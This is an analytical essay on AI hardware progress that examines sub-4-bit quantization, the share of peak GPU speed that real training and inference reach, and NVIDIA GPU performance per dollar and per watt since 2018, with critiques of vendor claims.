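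The estimate for four bits was too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues used one scale factor for each whole table of activations, which probably explains part of the large loss they found. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, used a Hadamard transform to spread out extreme values, fitted the rounding levels to the resulting distribution, and ignored gradients for numbers with large rounding errors. They trained models with 30 to 800 million weights, using the same number of bits for weights and activations. The last column divides the effective size by the number of bits to give a rough measure of the effective model size for a given amount of arithmetic.

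| Bits | Effective size | Effective size per bit (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 102% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.3 |

With both weights and activations at four bits, the earlier constants give an effective size of only 23%. The better method moved the optimum from about eight bits to four, but accuracy still falls steeply below four bits. A 2-bit model needs 4.4 times as many weights as a 4-bit one to reach the same loss. Even on a chip that ran 2-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 4-bit, the 2-bit model would take 2.2 times as long to run. These figures apply to running a model, not training it, because the backward pass in training still used 16 bits.

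Panferov and colleagues also found 4-bit integers slightly more accurate than FP4, whereas Dettmers and Zettlemoyer had generally found floating-point formats better. The best format seems to depend on the method, so the question is less settled than Dettmers suggests.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied training with low precision in both the forward and backward passes, on models with up to 910 million weights. Earlier scaling laws imply that a larger model or more data can always make up for rounding. The paper's law adds an error term that neither can remove.

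To see where such an error comes from, suppose a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but the format has only whole numbers. While the weight rounds to 0, training pushes its master copy up. Once the copy reaches 0.5, the weight rounds to 1, and training pushes the copy down three times as fast. The weight therefore keeps switching and spends about a quarter of its time at 1. If the loss is the squared distance from 0.25, its average is three times what it would be if the weight stayed at 0, and more training doesn't reduce it.

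Kim and colleagues found that with the best 4-bit recipe they tested, a 430-million-weight model's loss was 1.07% higher than with BF16, mostly because of the forward pass. This added loss doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow, while the rest of the avoidable loss does, so they predict that the best number of bits rises with the training budget. That would make 2-bit training less attractive for larger runs. However, the prediction comes from small models, and NVIDIA reported a gap of less than 0.4% for the far larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which kept some layers in higher precision.

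*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) shows mathematically that low precision need not cause a permanent error. With stochastic rounding, loss can fall just as fast as models and training runs grow, even with a fixed number of bits in the forward pass. This result requires exact values in the backward pass, which does two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic in training, so low precision could reduce computation only in the remaining third.

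### Two-bit and ternary weights

The case that number formats can go below four bits is much stronger if only the weights have to shrink. In ternary models, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it. BitNet b1.58 popularized ternary models in 2024 with a claim to match 16-bit models. A separate project, Spectra, trained ternary models with up to 3.9 billion weights, and Spectra 1.1 found that they gain more from extra data than from extra weights, according to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026).

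Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ParetoQ* that BitNet's claim relied on comparisons with weak 16-bit models. They tested one, 1.58, two, three and four bits, tuning the training method for each. They started from a finished 16-bit model and retrained it with rounded weights, rather than training from scratch in few bits. In a test with a fixed number of tokens, using about 90% for 16-bit training and 10% for retraining worked best.

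The table compares methods on Llama 3 8B. Each score is an average over five tests of science and common sense, where guessing would score about 35%.

| Method | Bits per weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 74.6% |
| GPTQ (rounding guided by sample data) | 2 | 35.9% |
| SpinQuant (rotation) | 2 | 38.1% |
| AQLM (codebook) | 2.02 | 64.1% |
| ParetoQ (retraining) | 2 | 71.2% |
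| BitNet-style retraining | 1.58 | 65.6% |
| ParetoQ | 1.58 | 69.0% |
| ParetoQ | 1 | 64.1% |

Rotation works much like the Hadamard transform. A codebook replaces each small group of weights with the index of the closest entry in a table. For example, with two bits per weight and groups of four, an 8-bit index selects one of 256 patterns. Codebooks help a lot without retraining, but retraining works better.

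Accuracy at two bits depends heavily on the quantization method. For the small model MobileLLM-1B, *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists an average score of 41.6% at two bits, 55.5% at three and 61.2% at four. With the ParetoQ method, the same model scores 61.0% at two bits, compared with 62.1% for the original model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit weights usually beat 4-bit weights at equal model size, which contradicts the 2022 result. Their 2-bit MobileLLM-1B scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million weights and used less memory. One-bit weights did worse than any of these.

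The result is less impressive than it looks for three reasons. First, some of the accuracy probably came from the extra data used in retraining, since the 4-bit version of the 600-million-weight model scored about a point higher than its 16-bit original. Second, the tests are easy by current standards. The 2-bit Llama 3 8B lost only 3.4 points on them, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 30%, from 6.15 to 8.0. Third, the comparison included no model with more than eight billion weights.

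Methods that quantize a model without retraining it are improving, especially on large models. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) found in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* that GPTQ, one such method, needed at least three bits on models with up to eight billion weights but worked at two bits on one with 70 billion. Better calibration data added 1.83 points at two bits on the smaller models. The gain was mostly on the kinds of tasks in that data, so it may not carry over to other uses.

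Combining low-precision weights with low-precision activations is harder. If rounding changes the weights W by E and the activations a by e, the error in their product is

(W + E)(a + e) − Wa = Ea + We + Ee

The last term appears only when both are rounded, and the errors also build up from layer to layer. *Few Bits, One Law* (Yi, Elgamal and colleagues, 2026) used rotations, fixed codebooks and retraining to reach 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 2-bit KV cache on models with up to eight billion weights. Perplexity was up to 14 times lower than with earlier methods. That ratio mostly reflects how badly the earlier methods failed, and is weaker evidence of how close the new one comes to 16-bit performance.

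Activations stayed at four bits even there, but the cache can work with fewer. Huang and colleagues cite a method called KVQuant that stores the cache in about three bits with little loss, and another that uses two bits for video models and makes the cache up to seven times smaller.

### Whether chips run them faster

Current NVIDIA datacenter GPUs have no fast arithmetic for 2-bit or ternary numbers, so software has to spend time expanding the weights to a longer format before multiplying. Liu and colleagues wrote a 2-bit program for the H100 that ran 1.24 times as fast as a good 4-bit one on a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, although it read about half as much data. On complete models with one to eight billion weights, it was barely faster. The results were better on a laptop processor, where 2-bit models were more accurate than 4-bit ones at the same speed. Ternary weights are even harder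 to handle, and programs often store them in two bits anyway.

This fits Dettmers's prediction that any further change would trade memory against computing efficiency. Liu and colleagues want NVIDIA to add 2-bit integers to its Tensor Cores. Such circuits are possible, since the older A100 could multiply 1-bit matrices four times as fast as 4-bit integer ones. However, it required both inputs to be one bit, which is too few for language models. Blackwell's main matrix instruction supports no format shorter than four bits.

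Many chips don't have FP4 arithmetic yet. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists matrix units from AMD, Intel, Arm and Apple, and in older NVIDIA GPUs, that are fast with 8-bit integers but can't multiply FP4 numbers. On those chips, 4-bit weights therefore usually don't speed up prefill.

Blackwell's existing circuits could make 2-bit storage more useful. The evenly spaced levels that ParetoQ uses for 2-bit weights are proportional to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are FP4 values. Ternary weights also fit FP4 exactly. A program could therefore store weights in two bits, expand them to FP4 without further rounding, and multiply them by 4-bit activations at full FP4 speed, if the expansion were fast enough.

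### The halvings that remain

Developers who are willing to retrain a model can store its weights in two bits instead of four. Compared with 16 bits, accuracy drops by about two to three points on easy tests and probably more on difficult work. Retraining takes about 30 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of the number used to train Llama 3 8B originally. Three bits is safer. With ParetoQ, Llama 3 3B lost 0.7 points at three bits and 2.0 at two. Going from two bits to one lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by another seven points, and a smaller model with 2-bit weights is a better use of the same memory.

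Arithmetic cannot be halved below four bits today, and the evidence suggests that building hardware for it would not be worthwhile. The figures in *QuEST* imply that, for the same accuracy, 3-bit arithmetic would need about 20% more compute than 4-bit, and 2-bit arithmetic more than twice as much. A better training method could change that, as *QuEST* did for four bits. For now, Dettmers is right that the gains end at four bits for arithmetic, but storage can be halved once more.

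## How much of the peak speed real workloads reach

If shorter numbers can't speed up arithmetic much further, developers can still try to use more of the speed their chips already have. They measure this with model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google proposed in *PaLM* (2022), a paper on the company's language model of that name. For a training run, the formula is

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second / peak FLOP/s

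The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. The forward pass takes one multiply-add and the backward pass takes two, and each multiply-add is two operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights each token uses are included. If a program discards results to save memory and computes them again later, the repeated work isn't counted because it doesn't advance the training.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good example because DeepSeek published all the necessary numbers. Its technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second on each GPU. The model uses 37 billion weights per token, so

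6 × 37 billion × 1,543 = 343 TFLOP/s

The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is 35% of the 16-bit peak (989 TFLOP/s) and 17% of the FP8 peak (1,979 TFLOP/s). Counting all 671 billion weights would give an impossible 314% of the FP8 peak.

The formula leaves out attention's own multiplications. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* includes them and reports 385 TFLOP/s, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. But the linear layers ran in FP8 and attention ran in BF16, so neither the FP8 peak nor the 16-bit peak is quite the right denominator. At the peak speed for each format, the FP8 work would have taken 17.3% of the actual running time and attention another 4.3%, so the fairest figure is about 22% of peak.

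### Fu's reply to Dettmers

Dan Fu's answer to Dettmers is based on this gap. According to Together AI, he said that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reached an MFU of around 20%, and that inference was often in the single digits. He also pointed to FP4 training, which developers had barely begun to use in December 2025. He called models a lagging indicator, because the models of the time had been trained on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced a model.

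The 20% is correct, but only relative to the FP8 peak. Published figures from other large runs look better:

| Training run | Chip | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 27 | 21% | – |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | 127 | 46% | – |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100 | 380–430 | 38–43% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
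| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | H100 | 390 | 39% | 20% |

The GPT-3 figure comes from Chowdhery and colleagues, and the Llama figures come from Meta. Meta trained Llama 3 in BF16 and Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8, but each GPU did about the same amount of useful arithmetic per second in both runs. The comparison is rough, because Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model and ran on at least twice as many GPUs. Still, MFU fell by half mainly because it is measured against the GPU's peak speed, which is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16.

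MFU can fall while training gets faster. Hu's BF16 run of Llama 3 8B used about 44% of the BF16 peak, and his fastest FP4 run was nearly twice as fast. On a chip whose FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, that speed is an MFU of about 22% when measured against the FP4 peak.

In its summary, Together AI also promises an "order of magnitude" gain from better software and hardware design. Perfect use of the chips would take a training run from 20% to 100% of peak speed, a fivefold gain, so the other factor of two would have to come from elsewhere, such as FP4 or newer chips. Counting FP8 as a further gain would largely be double counting, because the unused part of the FP8 peak is mostly the gain that training runs have not yet achieved from FP8.

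Fu is right about the lag, but it affects only when progress from better GPUs would end. If GPUs had stopped improving, models would keep getting better for a few years while developers moved to the best existing chips, and then that source of progress would be gone. Dettmers and Fu discussed both essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, where Dettmers again stressed the physical limits on moving data and Fu the unused capacity. Their positions are compatible because GPUs can be near their physical limits while workloads use only part of their capacity.

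### Where training time goes

Well-tuned matrix multiplications reach 80 to 90% of the H100's peak speed when run on their own, so most of the speed lost in training is lost between them. One cause is communication between GPUs, which would have taken about half of DeepSeek-V3's training time if DeepSeek hadn't overlapped it with computation.

Pipeline gaps are another. Developers often split a large model's layers into stages on different GPUs and pass small batches of text down the line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p stages and m small batches, the idle share in a simple schedule is

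(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Meta split Llama 3 405B into 16 pipeline stages. With a simple schedule, the GPUs would be idle 32% of the time with 32 small batches, or 48% of the time with 16. Meta lost far less because it gave each GPU several separate groups of layers, which shortens the gaps but requires more communication. When it doubled the number of GPUs to 16,384 without enlarging the total batch, each pipeline had half as many small batches, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

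Mixture-of-experts models also spread work unevenly across GPUs. If the busiest GPU receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, the others wait for it and the group can't exceed 67% of its peak speed in that step. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* also describes GPUs idling while data travels between experts.

Better software can shrink all these losses, but it can do less about the limit on power. The H100's published peak implies a clock rate of 1.83 GHz. If the power limit holds the chip to 1.5 GHz, it loses 18% of that peak before any other inefficiency. Software can recover some of this only by doing the same work with less energy. Meta also saw Llama 3's training speed vary by 1 to 2% over the day, as warmer midday air slowed the clocks.

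### Why serving uses less

Inference has no backward pass, so the 6 in the formula becomes a 2. Inference has a low MFU largely because of decode, during which the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much of this idle time can be avoided through software. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

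At full hardware speed, prefill takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Decode takes 868 milliseconds to read the weights a thousand times, plus half a millisecond per user to read the caches. With 870 users, prefill takes 0.87 seconds and decode 1.30, or 2.17 seconds if they run one after the other. "Chunked prefill" processes pieces of new prompts while the GPU reads memory for other users' answers, so both finish in about 1.3 seconds, 1.7 times as fast. Arithmetic and memory are then both fully busy, at least on paper, so adding users brings no further gain. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, they reach that limit at 130 users.

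Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput at a given batch size and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It stops helping once arithmetic speed limits throughput.

To see how far real systems fall short of peak speed, Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These limits cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The bandwidth figure also includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data, so it doesn't measure the memory alone.

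The fixed delay matters most when there are few users. Reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds at full bandwidth and 2.9 at 30%, both less than the delay. Part of the delay is avoidable. TileRT, an experimental engine, compiles the whole decode step into a single GPU program, so the chip doesn't stop and start between operations. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user with TileRT on one B200 server, about three times what a GB300 rack reached with ordinary engines. But it also notes that memory latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, hasn't improved between GPU generations.

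The need to answer users quickly keeps GPUs further below their peak speed than any of these factors. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an industry test of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system from November. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and a tenth of them waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second with almost no wait, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second, or 1.6% of the higher figure. (The two tests may not have used the same number of GPUs.) Software can improve both total output and speed per user, but it can't remove the trade-off between them, because a fast answer leaves little time to gather other users' requests into a batch.

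For AI agents, the share of peak speed may be even lower than "single digits". Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can serve at a guaranteed speed, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300. If that result is for the slowest guaranteed speed, 20 tokens a second, each GPU generates around 1,150 tokens a second. The model uses 49 billion weights per token, so this takes 113 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of the chip's dense FP4 peak. Prefill adds some arithmetic, but the system has already processed most of the text in agents' prompts.

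### What agents get from each chip

The best public evidence on serving comes from InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes it as a continuous test of hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. Until August 2026 it used prompts and answers of fixed length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) then added 393 recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. A typical request in these sessions has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and over 95% of the input can come from the KV cache if the system has kept those entries.

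This makes memory capacity unusually important. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server handled 384 sessions with 91% of the input in its HBM. A B200 server handling 196 sessions had only 73% there and fetched much of the rest from its slower CPU memory.

| Comparison | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B300 against H100 | Qwen3.5, AgentX | 12 times the performance per dollar |
| B300 against B200 | Qwen3.5, fixed lengths | 29% lower cost per token |
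| GB300 against GB200 | GLM 5.3, AgentX | 17% more tokens per chip, slightly higher cost per token |
| GB300 against AMD's MI355X, slowest output | GLM 5.3, AgentX | $0.037 against $0.043 per million tokens |
| GB300 against AMD's MI355X, fastest output | GLM 5.3, AgentX | $0.115 against $0.096 per million tokens |

The first row comes from Quilici and colleagues, the second from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, and the others from SemiAnalysis' pages comparing GB200 with GB300 and GB300 with MI355X. The B300 ran in FP4 in both its tests, while the B200 ran in FP8 and the H100 has no FP4 arithmetic, so these gains partly reflect the number format. The costs are total costs of ownership, which cover hardware, power and hosting, so these results differ from peak speed per dollar of purchase price.

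A twelvefold gain over the H100 is far larger than the increase in peak speed, but the gain depends on the workload. The H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, was competitive per dollar with the B200 on DeepSeek V4 when there were few users. It fell behind with many users because it ran out of HBM.

Vendors tend to report results from the favourable end of the range. NVIDIA reports that on AgentX the GB300 has "up to" 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200 and a tenth of the cost. In the test by Artificial Analysis, the GB300 served 41 times as many agents per GPU as the H200, but NVIDIA had tuned the GB300's software, while the benchmark's staff set up the H200. The company itself warns that the H200 may have more room to improve.

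AMD's results show how much software matters, because they vary more than physical differences between the chips can explain. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much HBM as the B200, yet NVIDIA's chips were over 20 times better on Qwen3.5 at one output speed when both used the same open-source engine, SGLang. On GLM 5.3, NVIDIA had up to a fivefold cost advantage with SGLang, but AMD beat the GB300 on cost over part of the range when it used its own engine, ATOM.

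### Faster serving on the same hardware

Within months of the first AgentX tests, developers had submitted more than 70 improvements to the software that serves models. Quilici and colleagues list the measured effects, which include the following:

| Change | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| Keep old cache entries in CPU memory instead of recomputing them (vLLM) | 82% |
| Compile one program for all text lengths instead of one per length (SGLang) | 27% |
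| Force pauses between prefills so that decode can proceed (SGLang) | 141% |
| Stream prefill through groups of layers on different GPUs (ATOM) | about 100% |
| Handle cache lookups in batches (NVIDIA's Dynamo) | 22% |
| Stop copying prompts that decode doesn't need (SGLang) | 13% |

These gains can't be multiplied together, because developers measured them on different models, engines and loads. Some also have drawbacks. The pauses between prefills raised the typical wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which would be unacceptable in most interactive products.

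Many of the changes fixed defects. One fix raised the share of reusable input that ATOM took from its cache from 5.6% to 96%. An attention program for a single request ran on only 16 of an AMD chip's 256 compute units. A bug in SGLang put cached data in the wrong place, so the model found the right answer in 2 of 128 tests instead of all 128, but a speed test would not have revealed the bug. Software still has room to get more speed from existing hardware, but part of that room comes from recent mistakes in adapting it to a new workload.

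Storage can help too, though it means buying more hardware. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which a shared pool of solid-state drives raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold on an eight-GPU B300 server. Without the pool, 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session.

### Epoch's inference index

Peak FLOP/s can also underrate new chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for the research group Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, according to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent workloads, but only 2.5 times the FP8 speed. Linking 72 GPUs instead of eight contributes a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of about 13 for the chip and its memory.

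The B300's larger, faster memory helps explain such a large factor. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB in four bits. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for users' caches. Eight B300s have 2,160 GB, which leaves 1,660 GB, enough for 12 times as many users. When its memory is full, the H100 server takes 24 milliseconds to read everything once, and the B300 server takes 35. Serving 12 times as many users in about 1.5 times as long raises decode throughput about eightfold from memory alone.

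In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose by a factor of nearly 1.8. Because the index estimates what chips can do on a fixed workload, the extra growth probably reflects larger memories and better links in newer hardware rather than better utilization. Those improvements came well after 2018, which weakens Dettmers's argument. Capacity can't outgrow computing power indefinitely, however, because, as Epoch AI argued in May, whichever of bandwidth and arithmetic grows more slowly limits growth in the long run.

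### How large the reserve is

A reasonable target for FP8 training runs is to reach the same fraction of their peak speed as 16-bit runs do. Going from DeepSeek-V3's 22% to 40% would make training 1.8 times as fast. Reaching the 80% that single matrix multiplications achieve would make it 3.6 times as fast, but would leave almost no time for communication, gaps or anything else.

Epoch's fitted values imply that well-tuned serving could speed up by at most 1.5 times where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3 times where memory is, though some of the memory gap is unavoidable communication. Agent serving currently has more to gain because its software is immature. Most of the tenfold or greater speedup that decode's very low MFU suggests is unattainable in practice, because idle arithmetic units can't produce tokens without data. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also points out that agents' need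 for arithmetic relative to memory varies widely, so no single chip can suit all of them.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects far more. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of doublings into a hundredfold gain. That would take nearly seven doublings that don't overlap, and it includes gains from changing the model itself as well as from using a given chip better.

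Utilization can't exceed 100%, so developers can put a chip's unused speed to work only once. New hardware can add more unused speed. MFU rose from 21% with GPT-3 to 46% with PaLM, then fell back to about 20% when FP8 doubled the peak. The extra unused speed came from the higher peak, so if peaks stopped rising, hardware would stop adding it. New kinds of models and workloads would still create inefficiencies to remove, as agents did in 2026. AI may also help developers remove them faster. Fu said on the January podcast that agents could already help write GPU programs, which he considers some of the hardest software work.

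The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest datacenter GPUs has grown by 68.7% a year. At that rate, a 1.8-fold gain from better utilization equals a little over one year of hardware progress, and a 3.3-fold gain equals a little over two years.

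## Performance per dollar and per watt since 2018

The speed of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs grew 68.7% a year, but that rate is per chip, and a chip can get faster just by becoming larger, hotter and more expensive. Dettmers's claim is about cost, so a fair test must divide speed by the price buyers paid. The V100 is the natural starting point because it was still NVIDIA's fastest datacenter GPU in 2018.

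### NVIDIA's thousandfold gains

NVIDIA's own figures suggest nothing like a peak. In his 2023 talk, Dally put the gain in single-chip inference speed at 1,000 times in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, raised this to 5,000 times by adding the B200. He splits both gains into factors:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
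|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, including Tensor Cores | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger die area | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

By this accounting, Dettmers looks largely right. Better manufacturing and a second die, which NVIDIA could in principle repeat, contribute a factor of 6. Number formats, instructions and sparsity contribute the remaining factor of 800. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's summary of the 2023 talk, contrasts this with the previous era, when engineers could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

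The split depends partly on how the gains are counted, though. Going from 32 bits to 8 shortens each number by a factor of 4, but Dally counts it as a gain of 16, which fits the rule that a multiplier's work grows with the square of the number's length. The Next Platform, a trade publication on datacenter computing, counts only the 4 and so attributes a factor of 100 to architecture. Dally doesn't apply the square rule consistently. In his second column, going from 8 bits to 4 adds only a factor of 2 instead of 4.

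His figure for manufacturing is probably too low. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and NVIDIA couldn't have built the H100's large Tensor Cores without the extra transistors. Peak speed depends on all these factors at once, so no breakdown can show how much each would have achieved alone.

NVIDIA also has a shorter version of the claim. A slide in Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*, shows "1,000X AI compute in eight years", from 19 TFLOP/s on Pascal in 2016 to 20,000 on Blackwell in 2024. The first figure is for FP16 and the last is for FP4 with sparsity. The fastest P100 reached 21.2 TFLOP/s, which makes the gain 943-fold, and it breaks down as follows:

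943 ≈ 2 (sparsity) × 4 (fewer bits) × 5.9 (first Tensor Cores) × 20 (dense FP16 since the V100)

The last factor compares the V100's 125 TFLOP/s with the 2,500 TFLOP/s of a B200 in a rack system. In an eight-GPU server, the B200 is about 10% slower, so the factor is 18 instead of 20. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) does part of this calculation. It removes only the gain from using fewer bits, so its result of 263 still includes the gains from sparsity and the first Tensor Cores.

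A twentyfold gain in seven years is still large, and none of it comes from a shorter number format. But NVIDIA achieved it with GPUs that use more power and more silicon and sell for much higher prices.

### Dividing by power, silicon and price

The next table shows each GPU's dense FP16 speed divided by three measures of resource use, and its memory bandwidth divided by price. A GFLOP/s is a billion operations per second. Prices are approximate launch prices from The Next Platform, using the midpoint where it gives a range. The GB200 is the B200 as sold in rack systems, and its price is the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU.

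| | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $27,500 | $37,500 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |
| FP16 GFLOP/s per watt | 71 | 417 | 780 | 1,413 | 2,083 |
| FP16 GFLOP/s per mm² of silicon | 35 | 153 | 378 | 1,215 | 1,560 |
| FP16 GFLOP/s per dollar | 4.2 | 12.5 | 21 | 36 | 67 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) | 146 | 90 | 133 | 122 | 213 |

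From the V100 to the GB200, dense FP16 speed rose 20-fold per chip, about tenfold per unit of silicon, and about fivefold per watt and per dollar, or 27% a year over seven years. Performance per dollar therefore did not peak in 2018, even excluding the gains from sparsity, shorter formats and the first Tensor Cores. Measured from the P100, as NVIDIA does, the gain per dollar is about 16-fold, far less than 1,000-fold.

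Power efficiency depends on the wattage at which NVIDIA runs the chip. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) compares three versions of Blackwell with the H100. The B100 runs at 700 watts, the same as the H100, and does 77% more FP16 arithmetic per watt. The GB200 runs at 1,200 watts and does only 47% more per watt than the H100. Its extra 500 watts add 750 TFLOP/s, or 1.5 TFLOP/s per watt, only slightly more than the H100's average of 1.4.

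Running the chip that hard still makes sense for a buyer because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. The Next Platform estimated that a cluster of 10,000 Blackwell GPUs would cost about $800 million and use about $540,000 of electricity in ten days. At that rate, electricity would cost roughly $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the purchase price.

NVIDIA's slide also shows energy per token falling 45,000-fold between Pascal and Blackwell, from 17,000 joules to 0.4. Peak speed per watt rose only about 240-fold between the P100 and the GB200, even when sparse FP4 is compared with FP16. The rest of the claimed gain must come largely from the choice of a model with 1.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would fill the memory of 225 P100s, and nobody would have tried to serve such a model on them.

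### Silicon stopped helping in 2022

The gain per unit of silicon is the largest in the table, but nearly all of it came before Blackwell. Between the V100 and the H100, NVIDIA moved to a much denser manufacturing process and got 7.9 times the speed from the same area. Blackwell uses only a slightly improved version of the H100's process, so NVIDIA doubled the area to add speed. Patel and Nishball calculate that the air-cooled B200 does only 14% more FP16 arithmetic per unit of silicon than the H100. The slower B100 does 11% less than the H100.

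The liquid-cooled version gains about 26%, which matches the 1.25-fold gain per die that Tom's Hardware reported at launch. Patel and Nishball call the 14% gain "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture" and attribute most of Blackwell's higher speed to extra silicon and lower-precision number formats.

Measuring throughput per transistor instead of per unit of area removes the effect of the manufacturing process. The V100 does 5.9 TFLOP/s of dense FP16 per billion transistors, the H100 12.4, the GB200 12.0 and Rubin 11.9. Throughput per transistor roughly doubled from the V100 to the H100 and has not improved since. This is probably the best hardware evidence for Dettmers's view that design improvements run out, although by this measure they ran out in 2022.

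It applies only to FP16, however. In FP8, Rubin does 52 TFLOP/s per billion transistors compared with Blackwell's 24.

### The trend across 102 GPUs

A handful of flagship chips with rough prices is thin evidence for a growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They used peak dense speeds, counted Tensor Cores wherever a chip had them, and substituted FP32 speeds for chips that predated FP16 hardware. They then fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

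Y = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, the annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For FP16 speed, β is about 0.48, which gives growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. (The earlier 68.7% figure covers only the fastest GPU of each year.) Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, so FP16 speed per dollar rose by about 41% a year (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41).

| | Growth per year, all 102 GPUs | Growth per year, fastest GPUs only |
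|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 69% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| Maximum power | 5% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 6% |

Maximum power grew more slowly than price, so performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar. For the fastest GPUs, FP16 speed per watt rose by 55% a year.

Memory bandwidth per dollar grew much more slowly, by 7.8% a year across all the GPUs and by 4.6% among those with the older GDDR memory. HBM made memory much faster, but the GPUs that use it cost so much more that most of the benefit per dollar disappeared. Among the fastest GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by 5.6% a year. At that rate it takes almost 13 years to double, while FP16 speed per dollar takes two years.

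Del Sozzo and colleagues use these results to criticise claims like the thousandfold one, which rests on five GPUs and implies growth of 138% a year. Their highest estimate, for FP16 with sparsity, is 73%. Their results also differ from Epoch AI's earlier work, which found that FP16 speed per dollar without sparsity grew 30% a year. Epoch covered more kinds of chips and analysed ordinary cores and Tensor Cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this because the two compete for space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other. Their approach seems better for measuring what a buyer gets.

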